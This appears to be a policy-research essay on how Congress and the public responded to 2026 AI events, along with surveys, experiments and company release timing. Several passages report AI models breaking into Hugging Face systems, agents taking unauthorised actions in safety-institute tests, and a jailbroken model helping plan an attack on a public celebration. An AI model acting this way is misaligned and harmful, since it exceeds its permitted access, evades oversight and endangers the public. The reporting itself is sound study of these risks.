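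One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn much about AI.

The majority party's leaders did very little. The House had only four working days left before the elections of 3 November, and Johnson used them for a narrow bill on data centres. He said on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted it would make progress, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. According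 to several senators in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republicans barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September.

The industry was also divided over what Congress should do. Four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. But in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups thought they might let the industry police itself.

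### The accord and order of 29 September

Johnson had proposed that Congress meet with the heads of the AI companies. On 15 September he said that he and Trump were "summoning" them, and two weeks later nearly two dozen technology leaders came to lunch at the White House. Trump, OpenAI's president, and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

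Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether they work, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already did some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no enforcement mechanism, though according to its text it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

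The September warnings seem to have led to the accord, since Johnson's idea, the invitations and the lunch all came after them. But the accord's contents fit the July incident better. It does not deal with extinction or slowing development. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor models' capabilities and "ensure models do not hack or access technical systems". Coxon's warning may have made a response necessary, and the break-in may have determined what that response covered.

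The self-regulatory form of the response predated both events. Kahn and Forlini recount that by mid-July the White House was considering a self-regulatory body for frontier AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Johnson had said on 15 September that the companies could "self-police", and the accord let them do so.

The lunch was also meant to address local opposition to data centres, which was strong in both parties with an election five weeks away. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs. A similar meeting might have taken place without any warning about extinction.

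Hours after the lunch, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order kept the existing legal definition and gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, traces the idea to Trump's speech at the United Nations a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then put two names to a vote on his social network. The order did nothing about the risks that Coxon described. The government adopted the new term for all AI in the same week that Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence.

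In the Senate that day, Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies would have had to give the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release and report serious incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they threatened national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards also had to address the "patchwork" of state laws. He also stressed the race with China. Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Thune and Klobuchar. Josh Hawley broke with his party's leaders that day by calling for mandatory testing before release.

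On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This is presumably the committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" that he had promised at the lunch. Downs would expect such a body to outlast the alarm that led to it.

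### A proof with no victim

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

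The proof is a useful test case because it demonstrated ability without an accompanying danger. Nobody lost data, and no foreign rival was ahead. Outsiders had checked the proof within a day, so legislators did not have to rely on the company's word.

No hearing, letter, bill or official statement appears to have followed in the next two weeks. On 4 December, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still discussed the proof as a matter for mathematicians. The lack of a political response is difficult to prove, since a member of Congress may have mentioned the proof in a speech or asked for a private briefing. The timing was also poor for attracting political attention. Golden (2026) reported in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge published the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, the most valuable in history.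 Thanksgiving fell six days after publication, in the quiet weeks between an election and a new Congress.

Governments reacted to some earlier demonstrations within two weeks. South Korea responded two days after AlphaGo, and the first American bill on DeepSeek came nine days after the model's release. After ChatGPT, however, most governments took months to act. Officials may also cite the proof years later as a sign of progress, as they did with AlphaGo.

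### How the reactions differed

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Coxon's warning | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| First political response | One day after OpenAI's disclosure; first bills after two | One day | None apparent after two weeks |
| Kind of response | Letters to one company, a request for a briefing, bills on audits and shutdown | Calls for a special session, a select committee and a ban; then a White House lunch and a voluntary accord | None apparent |
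| Frame | Security, and control over models | Human extinction; for Republican leaders, the race with China | Mathematics |
| Binding outcome | No federal law by early October; a class action against OpenAI | No federal law by early October | None apparent by 4 December |

The incident and the warning drew equally fast but different kinds of responses. In July members could ask specific questions, such as when the models reached the internet and whether anyone was monitoring them. Ogles and Ramirez could sign the same letter because they could request a briefing without taking a position on AI's future. In September members first had to decide whether they believed Coxon. Those who did had no single failure to correct, so they called for procedural steps, such as a new committee, or sweeping measures, such as a ban.

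The columns of the table are not independent. AFP connected the September warnings to the July break-in, and reported that Anthropic had disclosed a similar scare. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. On 28 September, a day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Some of the same people were involved in both episodes. Lieu brought back his July bill, and Warner kept asking for testing before release. Casar, who had written to OpenAI, now backed Sanders's ban.

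Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made a similar argument about the July break-in. He told Kahn and Forlini that it might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only a few months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. If he is right, the September statements should not all be attributed to Coxon's post alone, because earlier events also contributed. It is unknown how many members would have spoken up if Coxon had posted the same words in June.

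A researcher could partly separate the two by coding the reasons members gave, distinguishing those who mentioned only Coxon's claim from those who mentioned both the claim and the break-in. People do not always know or admit what changed their minds, but the members' posts are public and dated.

### Harm, threat or capability

Capability alone is the weakest explanation for these reactions. The proof was at least as striking an achievement as the break-in, and much easier to admire, yet it appears to have produced no official response. AlphaGo threatened nobody either, but it showed South Korea that a foreign rival was ahead. The proof came from an American company, so it gave Washington no such sign. If Beijing reacted to the proof, that would be good evidence that this difference matters.

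Harm explains some of what happened in July, because the victim of a break-in can sue, whereas nobody can sue over a warning or a theorem. Duball reports that a law firm and an advocacy group have filed a class action against OpenAI under a California law on computer fraud. If that case succeeds, a court might produce a binding result before Congress does. But the reaction in September was larger than the one in July even though Coxon's post harmed nobody, so the amount of harm does not predict the amount of attention. On the accumulation view, September was partly a late reaction to July's harm, and the evidence cannot rule that out.

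Perceived threat fits all three cases best. The break-in and the warning both persuaded some politicians that AI was dangerous, and the proof apparently did not. But this explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that politicians saw a threat is that they reacted, then the threat explains nothing. One would need a measure of threat from before the reaction, such as what independent experts said on the first day. Even that would not be simple for the Riemann proof. Williams asks in the article's subtitle whether the result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and an AI that can solve a problem that defeated people for more than 150 years could presumably reason well about other things. Politicians could have argued from the proof that AI was dangerous, but no legislator with a bill appears to have done so.

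Birkland would say that an event needs people who can use it politically. In July, Warner, Lieu and Moran had proposals they could tie to the break-in. In September, members faced an election and had an opponent in the White House, and Democrats could promise to act if they won. The proof gave neither party a campaign issue.

Earlier events suggest that the effect of insider warnings depends on what people have already seen. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019 followed no event that had alarmed the public, and Congress barely reacted. The warnings of spring 2023 came after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and Coxon's came after Mythos and the break-in. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the warnings also differed in who gave them and how extreme they were.

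None of the three explanations accounts for the lack of a binding outcome. Trump signed the June order after Mythos but called the September warnings a hoax. One reason may be that no agency is responsible for preventing human extinction. Another may be that Trump, Johnson and Cruz could each stop a bill, and none had changed his mind about competition with China. Robles reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the subject afterward.

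## Surveys, experiments and demonstrations for lawmakers

Some members of Congress reacted publicly to Coxon's warning or to the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody knows what each of them would have thought without those events. Opinion surveys and experiments come closer to answering that kind of question, but most involve ordinary citizens. There is very little evidence on what happens after organisers show AI to lawmakers in private.

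### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the answers, and Pew published the survey dates with the full results.

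| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Between the second survey and the third, concern rose by 14 points, while the share of people with mixed feelings fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Concern has barely changed since.

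The survey dates make it hard to attribute the rise in concern to ChatGPT's launch alone. The 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released the chatbot, and concern was only one point higher than a year earlier. The rise came in the next seven and a half months. Millions more people tried chatbots in those months, but GPT-4 and the public warnings of spring 2023 also came then. Perhaps people needed more than two weeks with the technology to start worrying about it, or perhaps the warnings worried them.

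Later events did not visibly change the answers. The 2025 survey came less than five months after DeepSeek R1 alarmed Washington. The 2026 survey came eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, while export controls were keeping its sister model offline. The 2026 survey had 3,488 adult respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the two-point rise since 2025 could easily be due to chance. Over the same three years, legislators talked about AI more and US states passed more laws on it, so political attention has not simply followed the public's level of concern.

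A second series of surveys grew out of interest in the possibility of AI systems with feelings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and 1,169 different ones in April and May 2023. The share who agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent, and the share who thought it may harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 per cent.

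Opinions on policy moved less. Support for banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering, rose from 57.7 to 61.5 per cent. The rise narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for asking many questions, some of which would appear to show a change by chance. Support was already high in 2021, when the median forecaster had expected 24.4 per cent of the public to back such a ban, so there was considerable unease a year before anyone could use ChatGPT.

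Neither series can be used to identify a cause, because ChatGPT became available to the whole country at once and left no comparable group of Americans without it. The two surveys by Anthis and colleagues were also 17 months apart, and between them a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. That claim may have affected answers about sentient machines as much as anything OpenAI did. Ideally, a survey would already have been under way on the day of the launch, so that people who answered the day before could be compared with people who answered the day after. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch.

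The newest polls suggest that worry about AI is shifting towards jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. General concern was flat over those two years, although McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found it rising among the young. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes the mood partly to alarming headlines about job losses, losses that it says are much rarer than people think. On that account, people are reacting more to predictions than to what they have seen AI do.

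People also see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent thought so for themselves. Republicans and Democrats were less than two points apart on the risk to society. The gap between age groups was larger, with 57.4 per cent of those aged 18 to 25 seeing a high risk, against 44.1 per cent of those over 64.

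Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49 per cent of them used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, but only 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40 per cent expected a negative one. Concern stayed level as use grew. People who took up chatbots may have liked them from the start, so only an experiment can show whether using one changes a person's opinion.

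### Using AI and hearing about it

In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia report such an experiment, which they ran in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did the same three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone about jobs, AI and politics.

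The researchers had preregistered a prediction that using the chatbot would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but neither happened. People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to expect a machine, or a colleague with better technical skills, to take their job within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

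Yet the same people placed themselves further to the left than the control group did and supported government training programmes more strongly. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who find AI useful expect to do well themselves and start thinking about those who will not. They had not registered that explanation in advance, so it still needs testing, but it fits the American finding that people see twice as much risk for society as for themselves.

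Every participant already had an account, so the experiment could not reproduce the surprise of a first encounter, which is much of what a launch provides. Many were still beginners (23 per cent said they never used their account), and the researchers think the effect would be larger on complete novices.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv studied what happens to people when AI makes decisions about them. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises their study of more than 1,500 American workers. In February 2023 the researchers hired people for small online jobs and told some that an algorithm, and others that a member of staff, had decided whether they got the better-paid task. As part of the job, the workers read expert comments that were mostly optimistic about AI, mostly pessimistic about it, or about fashion. Four to seven days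 later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, they said whether they wanted algorithms to replace people in public decisions such as where to send police patrols or who should get food stamps.

Working for an algorithm made people less satisfied with their assignment and less careful in their work. It did not change their views on public policy, whether the algorithm had treated them well or badly, but reading comments did. Hopeful comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and gloomy comments made them 8 points less likely. Neither kind had much effect on support for using AI in parole decisions, which most people firmly opposed at the start.

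Managers who decide whether an office adopts AI seem easier to frighten than to encourage. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 of them in the United States and Britain in November 2025 and showed each one of three two-minute videos. The first summarised research on AI's productivity gains, the second summarised research on the jobs AI might replace, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

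The video about jobs reduced managers' intention to adopt or recommend AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of those who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if it had no effect. It also reduced their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not planning to use people in place of software. The productivity video had no average effect. Managers reported these workplace plans minutes after watching, and postponing an AI purchase does not necessarily mean that a manager now wants AI regulated as a voter.

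The three experiments appear to show that using AI does not raise worry, while information about its consequences can shift views. The evidence about use comes mostly from Haslberger and colleagues, because taking orders from an algorithm is a different experience from using a chatbot. Information did shift views, but the findings differ on which kind matters more. Merritt and colleagues found that only bad news changed views on average, whereas Margalit and Raviv found, more surprisingly, that good news had a larger effect than bad.

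Prior beliefs probably explain the difference. Over 70 per cent of the managers already felt positive about AI, so they learned little from praise of it. Most of the online workers opposed handing public decisions to algorithms, so the positive information was new to them. If so, a demonstration that alarms an optimistic audience could have little effect on one that is already worried.

Information does not reliably change policy preferences either. Haslberger and colleagues cite studies in which telling people about automation changed their beliefs about its risks but not the policies they wanted. They also cite an experiment in which such information increased support for slowing technological change.

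None of these experiments showed participants an AI doing something dangerous. A demonstration of a chatbot improving an email seems to calm people, but it is unclear how a demonstration of hacking would affect them.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Legislators have staff, party positions and very little time, so they may not react as workers or managers do. The largest experiment on them, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or a plain introduction to the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics.

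The stories were about events, so they are the closest thing in this research to news of a demonstration. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples the growing competition between the United States and China and the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly detained because of a facial recognition error. Every message also invited the office to a webinar for legislators that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked the link to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

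Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the plain introduction, and stories by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. Ethics drew as much interest as competition. Offices responded more in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

A relative increase of a third can be small in absolute terms. If 3 offices in 100 responded to the plain introduction, a story would have raised that to 4. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed a follow-up questionnaire on AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got 129 replies, less than 2 per cent, which they describe as typical. More offices presumably clicked a link, since that takes less effort than filling in a questionnaire. Still, an organiser who invites legislators to a demonstration should expect most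 to ignore the invitation and those who come to be unusually interested already.

The result also counts against the idea that vividness moves politicians. Emails with any content about AI did better than a plain introduction, but those about an arrest or a race with China did no better than a fact sheet. However, an email can only be so vivid, and clicks are weak evidence of whether lawmakers will act on legislation.

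Legislators might respond to the same stories along party lines today. Jacobson and colleagues describe 2019 to 2022 as a period when Democrats and Republicans in state legislatures could cooperate on AI, because neither party had claimed the issue and experts without party ties had influence. They argue that cooperation became harder as AI was linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on.

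### Showing AI to lawmakers

Some organisers think seeing AI at work can achieve what an email cannot. Two software engineers founded the non-profit CivAI in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch convinced them that AI was an urgent issue. The group builds interactive software that shows how AI can be misused, and calls this kind of evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". It has given more than 100 briefings to government bodies and civil society groups.

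The British experiment shows that evidence people get from using AI themselves is still open to dispute. People who used ChatGPT for office work came away thinking AI was less of a threat, but people who watch it forge a politician's voice may well come away thinking it is more of one. Both groups have seen something true, but neither has learned how often such forgery happens or how much damage it does.

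At a dinner with legislators in May 2023, Sam Altman gave a reassuring demonstration by having ChatGPT write them a speech. That month Senator Blumenthal gave a more unsettling one when he opened the hearing at which Altman testified. He played a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in a clone of his own voice, which software had made from his speeches. House members had heard a cloned voice at Adam Schiff's hearing four years earlier, but by 2023 far more of the audience had used the technology behind it. Crowded briefings followed that summer, though they would probably have happened without the demonstrations, because ChatGPT had been public for over five months by the hearing and any member could try it at home.

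At an event in Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI gave California legislative staff a demonstration whose subject was Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblymember who had agreed to take part. It included forged emails, fake news stories and a clone of his voice and image. Lowenthal called it "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

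Lowenthal is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the Assembly's privacy committee, so the subject was not new to him. Legislatures were also already acting on it. Montana had just become the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes, and California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before. A new deepfake bill in Sacramento that summer would therefore be weak evidence that the demonstration had an effect. CivAI's founders do not recommend policies, which may help them get invited. In Kingdon's terms, they supply a problem and leave the solution to others.

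On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for safety legislation, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building, where visitors could try tools that faked audio and misreported the positions of drones. The group's announcement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), quotes its director, Jason Green-Lowe, as "confident this exhibition will help motivate Congress to pass legislation". It names one member of Congress who attended, Bill Foster, a physicist who had once chaired a House task force on AI. The other visitors from Congress were staff. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had still not passed the kind of law the group wanted.

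On 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the House Homeland Security Committee and a research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to a closed session. Members put their own questions to models whose safeguards had been removed. An ordinary model refused to help plan an attack on a public celebration, but an altered one complied. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the committee, quotes August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, calling the experience "really scary". Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck by how easily anyone could get such tools.

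Ogles was also one of the two members who asked OpenAI for a briefing after the July break-in. He would probably have asked even without the April session, since such requests are part of his job. A staff memo or draft bill that cited the session would be much better evidence of its influence.

Accounts of these events record who attended and what some of them said afterward, but none records what the audience did next. The reported reactions are also a biased sample, because members who were bored had little reason to talk to a reporter. Among the private briefings, Anthropic's own about Mythos had the clearest sequel, as it came before the meeting with the banks. Unlike the officials who called that meeting, most members of Congress have no obvious next step after a demonstration.

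### The missing experiment

No one seems to have invited randomly chosen legislative offices to an AI demonstration and then counted their bills, but researchers have tried most parts of such a study separately. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that he had briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills, randomly assigning the information they received so that he could see whether it changed their positions.

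Researchers can also measure what legislators do later, which avoids the problem of offices that never reply. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent summaries of research to 3,034 randomly chosen state legislative offices during the pandemic, up to 75 emails each, and sent nothing to another 1,016. They then searched the legislators' public posts. Legislators who were sent the summaries published 24 per cent more posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. Technical terms rose by 67 per cent, but references to producing new knowledge fell by 31 per cent, so a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could have reached different conclusions from the same data. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a randomised trial in the US Congress that looked for research in legislation itself, which is closer still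 to what a study of demonstrations would need.

Researchers could test whether AI demonstrations change lawmakers' attention by inviting a random half of the 7,300 state legislative offices to one and counting every office's bills, speeches and hearing questions on AI over the next two sessions. They would have to compare all the invited offices, including those that didn't attend, with the uninvited ones, because the offices that attended would already have been more interested in AI.

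Few offices would attend, so the experiment would miss even a very large effect. Suppose that one office in ten would sponsor an AI bill anyway, and that attending the demonstration doubles that rate. If 5 per cent of the invited offices attend, 10.5 per cent of the invited half will sponsor bills, against 10 per cent of the rest. With 3,650 offices in each half, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.7 points. About one invited office in five would have to attend for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

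A better design would recruit offices first and then assign them by lot. If 400 offices applied for places, the organiser could show the demonstration to 200 of them immediately and to the other 200 after the sessions ended. The same doubling would then mean 40 offices with a bill instead of 20, a gap of ten percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points, so the study would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the effect. The result would apply only to offices interested enough to apply, but those are the offices that demonstrations reach anyway.

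A third group could receive the same facts on paper. Without it, a researcher could not tell whether legislators responded to seeing the AI or just to spending an hour on the subject, and the email experiment gives some reason to expect a small difference. Researchers could also show some offices a useful ability and others a dangerous one. People who did not know which group an office belonged to could then read its bills and record whether each bill promoted or restricted AI.

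A harder problem is that legislators talk to one another. If a member who saw the demonstration persuades a colleague in the comparison group to co-sponsor a bill, the measured effect shrinks even though the demonstration's actual effect has grown. Assigning whole states to one group or the other would limit this problem but leave only 50 units to compare.

Such a study would also test only one way a demonstration can work. A legislator at a private session sees the AI while voters, reporters and party leaders do not. When Lee Sedol lost, and when DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download chart, all of these groups saw it within the same few days, and some politicians may have acted mainly because everyone else was talking about it. An experiment with invitations leaves out that pressure, so even if it found no effect, the launch of ChatGPT could still have changed what legislators did.

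## How companies choose when and how to show a model

Companies choose when to release their models, whereas a researcher can randomly select which legislators to invite to a demonstration. A company's reasons for choosing a date determine whether that choice distorts the apparent effect of the release.

Companies and their critics say a company may want to beat a rival to the news, let society get used to AI gradually, keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, or influence policy. One release can serve all four motives, and no company is likely to admit that it wanted to draw attention away from a competitor. But the motives lead to different choices of date and form, which outsiders can observe.

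| Motive | Expected date | Expected form | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a rival | Just before or after a competitor's launch | Public, even if unfinished | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Let society adapt | Frequent small steps, whatever else is happening | Public, with the faults admitted | OpenAI's stated policy since 2023 |
| Prevent misuse | When defenders have had time to prepare | Restricted, with few technical details | The cryptography findings of December 2026 |
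| Influence policy | Before a vote or summit, or alongside a proposal | Well publicised, with an argument attached | Amodei's essay of June 2026 |

### The ChatGPT launch

In mid-November 2022, an executive told OpenAI's staff to release a chatbot to the public in two weeks. This confused some of them, because the company had spent the year on GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that explains the decision, citing people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings. They told Roose that some top executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 came out, and thought that quickly releasing one built on an older model would bring in feedback for the new one. Staff updated an existing chatbot and released it 13 days after the instruction.

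The technology behind ChatGPT was familiar to specialists. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike said that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests were not much different from those of its predecessors, but that people found it easier to use. According to Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, the team did not see it as a completely new risk, so they held it to roughly the standard they had used before.

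On OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, so the night before ChatGPT's release the company was still undecided whether to launch. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the approaching holidays had pushed the team to get something out.

Expectations for ChatGPT were low inside OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times account quoted in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2 Google suits up* (2023). Some employees bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Turley remembered thinking on the first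 day that the dashboard was broken, and on the third that the craze would certainly die off. Sam Altman told staff much the same at the Christmas party.

Accounts of ChatGPT's success as an accident began to appear within ten weeks of the launch, some of them from employees speaking anonymously. The people who built it had some reason to remember it that way, since an accident sounds better than a race and less reckless than a plan, but OpenAI's behaviour fits the accounts. The company ran out of computing capacity and database connections. It had left out saved conversations, the first feature users asked for. Many of its employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that its leaders had not told the board either, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch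 on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner is not a friendly witness, since she later voted to remove Altman, but a company planning a political event would normally warn its directors.

Altman spent the following weeks trying to reduce the attention. In December he asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. Two people familiar with his views told Roose that he worried too much hype could provoke a regulatory backlash. In late January 2023 he flew to Washington to explain the chatbot to legislators and correct misconceptions.

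The OpenAI release that led to the largest shift in political attention was not planned to cause one. No participant mentions a hearing or a bill as a reason for the date. The launch is therefore more useful to researchers than most, because political timing by OpenAI cannot explain the jump in speeches and news that followed. However, the date did depend on what OpenAI thought its rivals were about to do.

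### Releases near a rival's event

Other launches have fallen close to a competitor's. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and was hurrying its own products. It announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. A Bard advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. On 15 February 2024 OpenAI revealed Sora, which makes videos, within hours of Google announcing Gemini 1.5. On 13 May that year OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model people could talk to, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

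Google had published its conference date weeks ahead, so in the last case OpenAI knew the two events would fall close together, whatever its reasons were. For Sora, the only evidence is that the two announcements came close together, which could be coincidence because large companies announce so many things. The ChatGPT launch is better documented because people inside OpenAI described the fear of rivals before anyone had much reason to invent it.

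Racing also makes the political effect of any one model harder to measure. When two companies show their models within a day of each other, researchers cannot separate the models' effects by counting speeches the following week. Two launches close together can also make more of an impression on legislators than one would, even if neither company was thinking about politics.

Investors are another audience. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic in early September as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. These aims can conflict. On 1 September OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model widely, but that the model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its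 strongest hacking abilities at first. The announcement both promoted the model and warned about it, and it is hard to tell which purpose determined its timing.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI publicly argues for releasing models frequently, which it calls iterative deployment, on the grounds that people adjust better to a series of small steps than to one large one. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch, it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and put regulation in place while the stakes are still relatively low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people across most tasks.) OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that developers learn from each system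 how to make the next one safe.

The launch of ChatGPT supports the argument about feedback but not the one about policymakers. Everyone who described the decision mentioned feedback from users to OpenAI, and Chen said that there is no substitute for letting models have contact with the world. No account of November 2022 mentions anyone arguing that legislators needed time to prepare, and Altman's first concern about legislators afterwards was a backlash. OpenAI may sincerely believe the argument about policymakers, and has acted on it since, but it explained its most important release that way only later.

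ChatGPT also shows a weakness in the argument. OpenAI had reached it in small steps, several of them public, but politicians did not notice because the earlier models had reached developers and not voters. Frequent releases can prepare a society only if people are paying attention to them. Once people are, each step may also seem less remarkable. Roose wondered in his column whether the next model would seem less shocking now that people were adjusting to powerful AI. If so, the policy could reduce alarm without producing any regulation.

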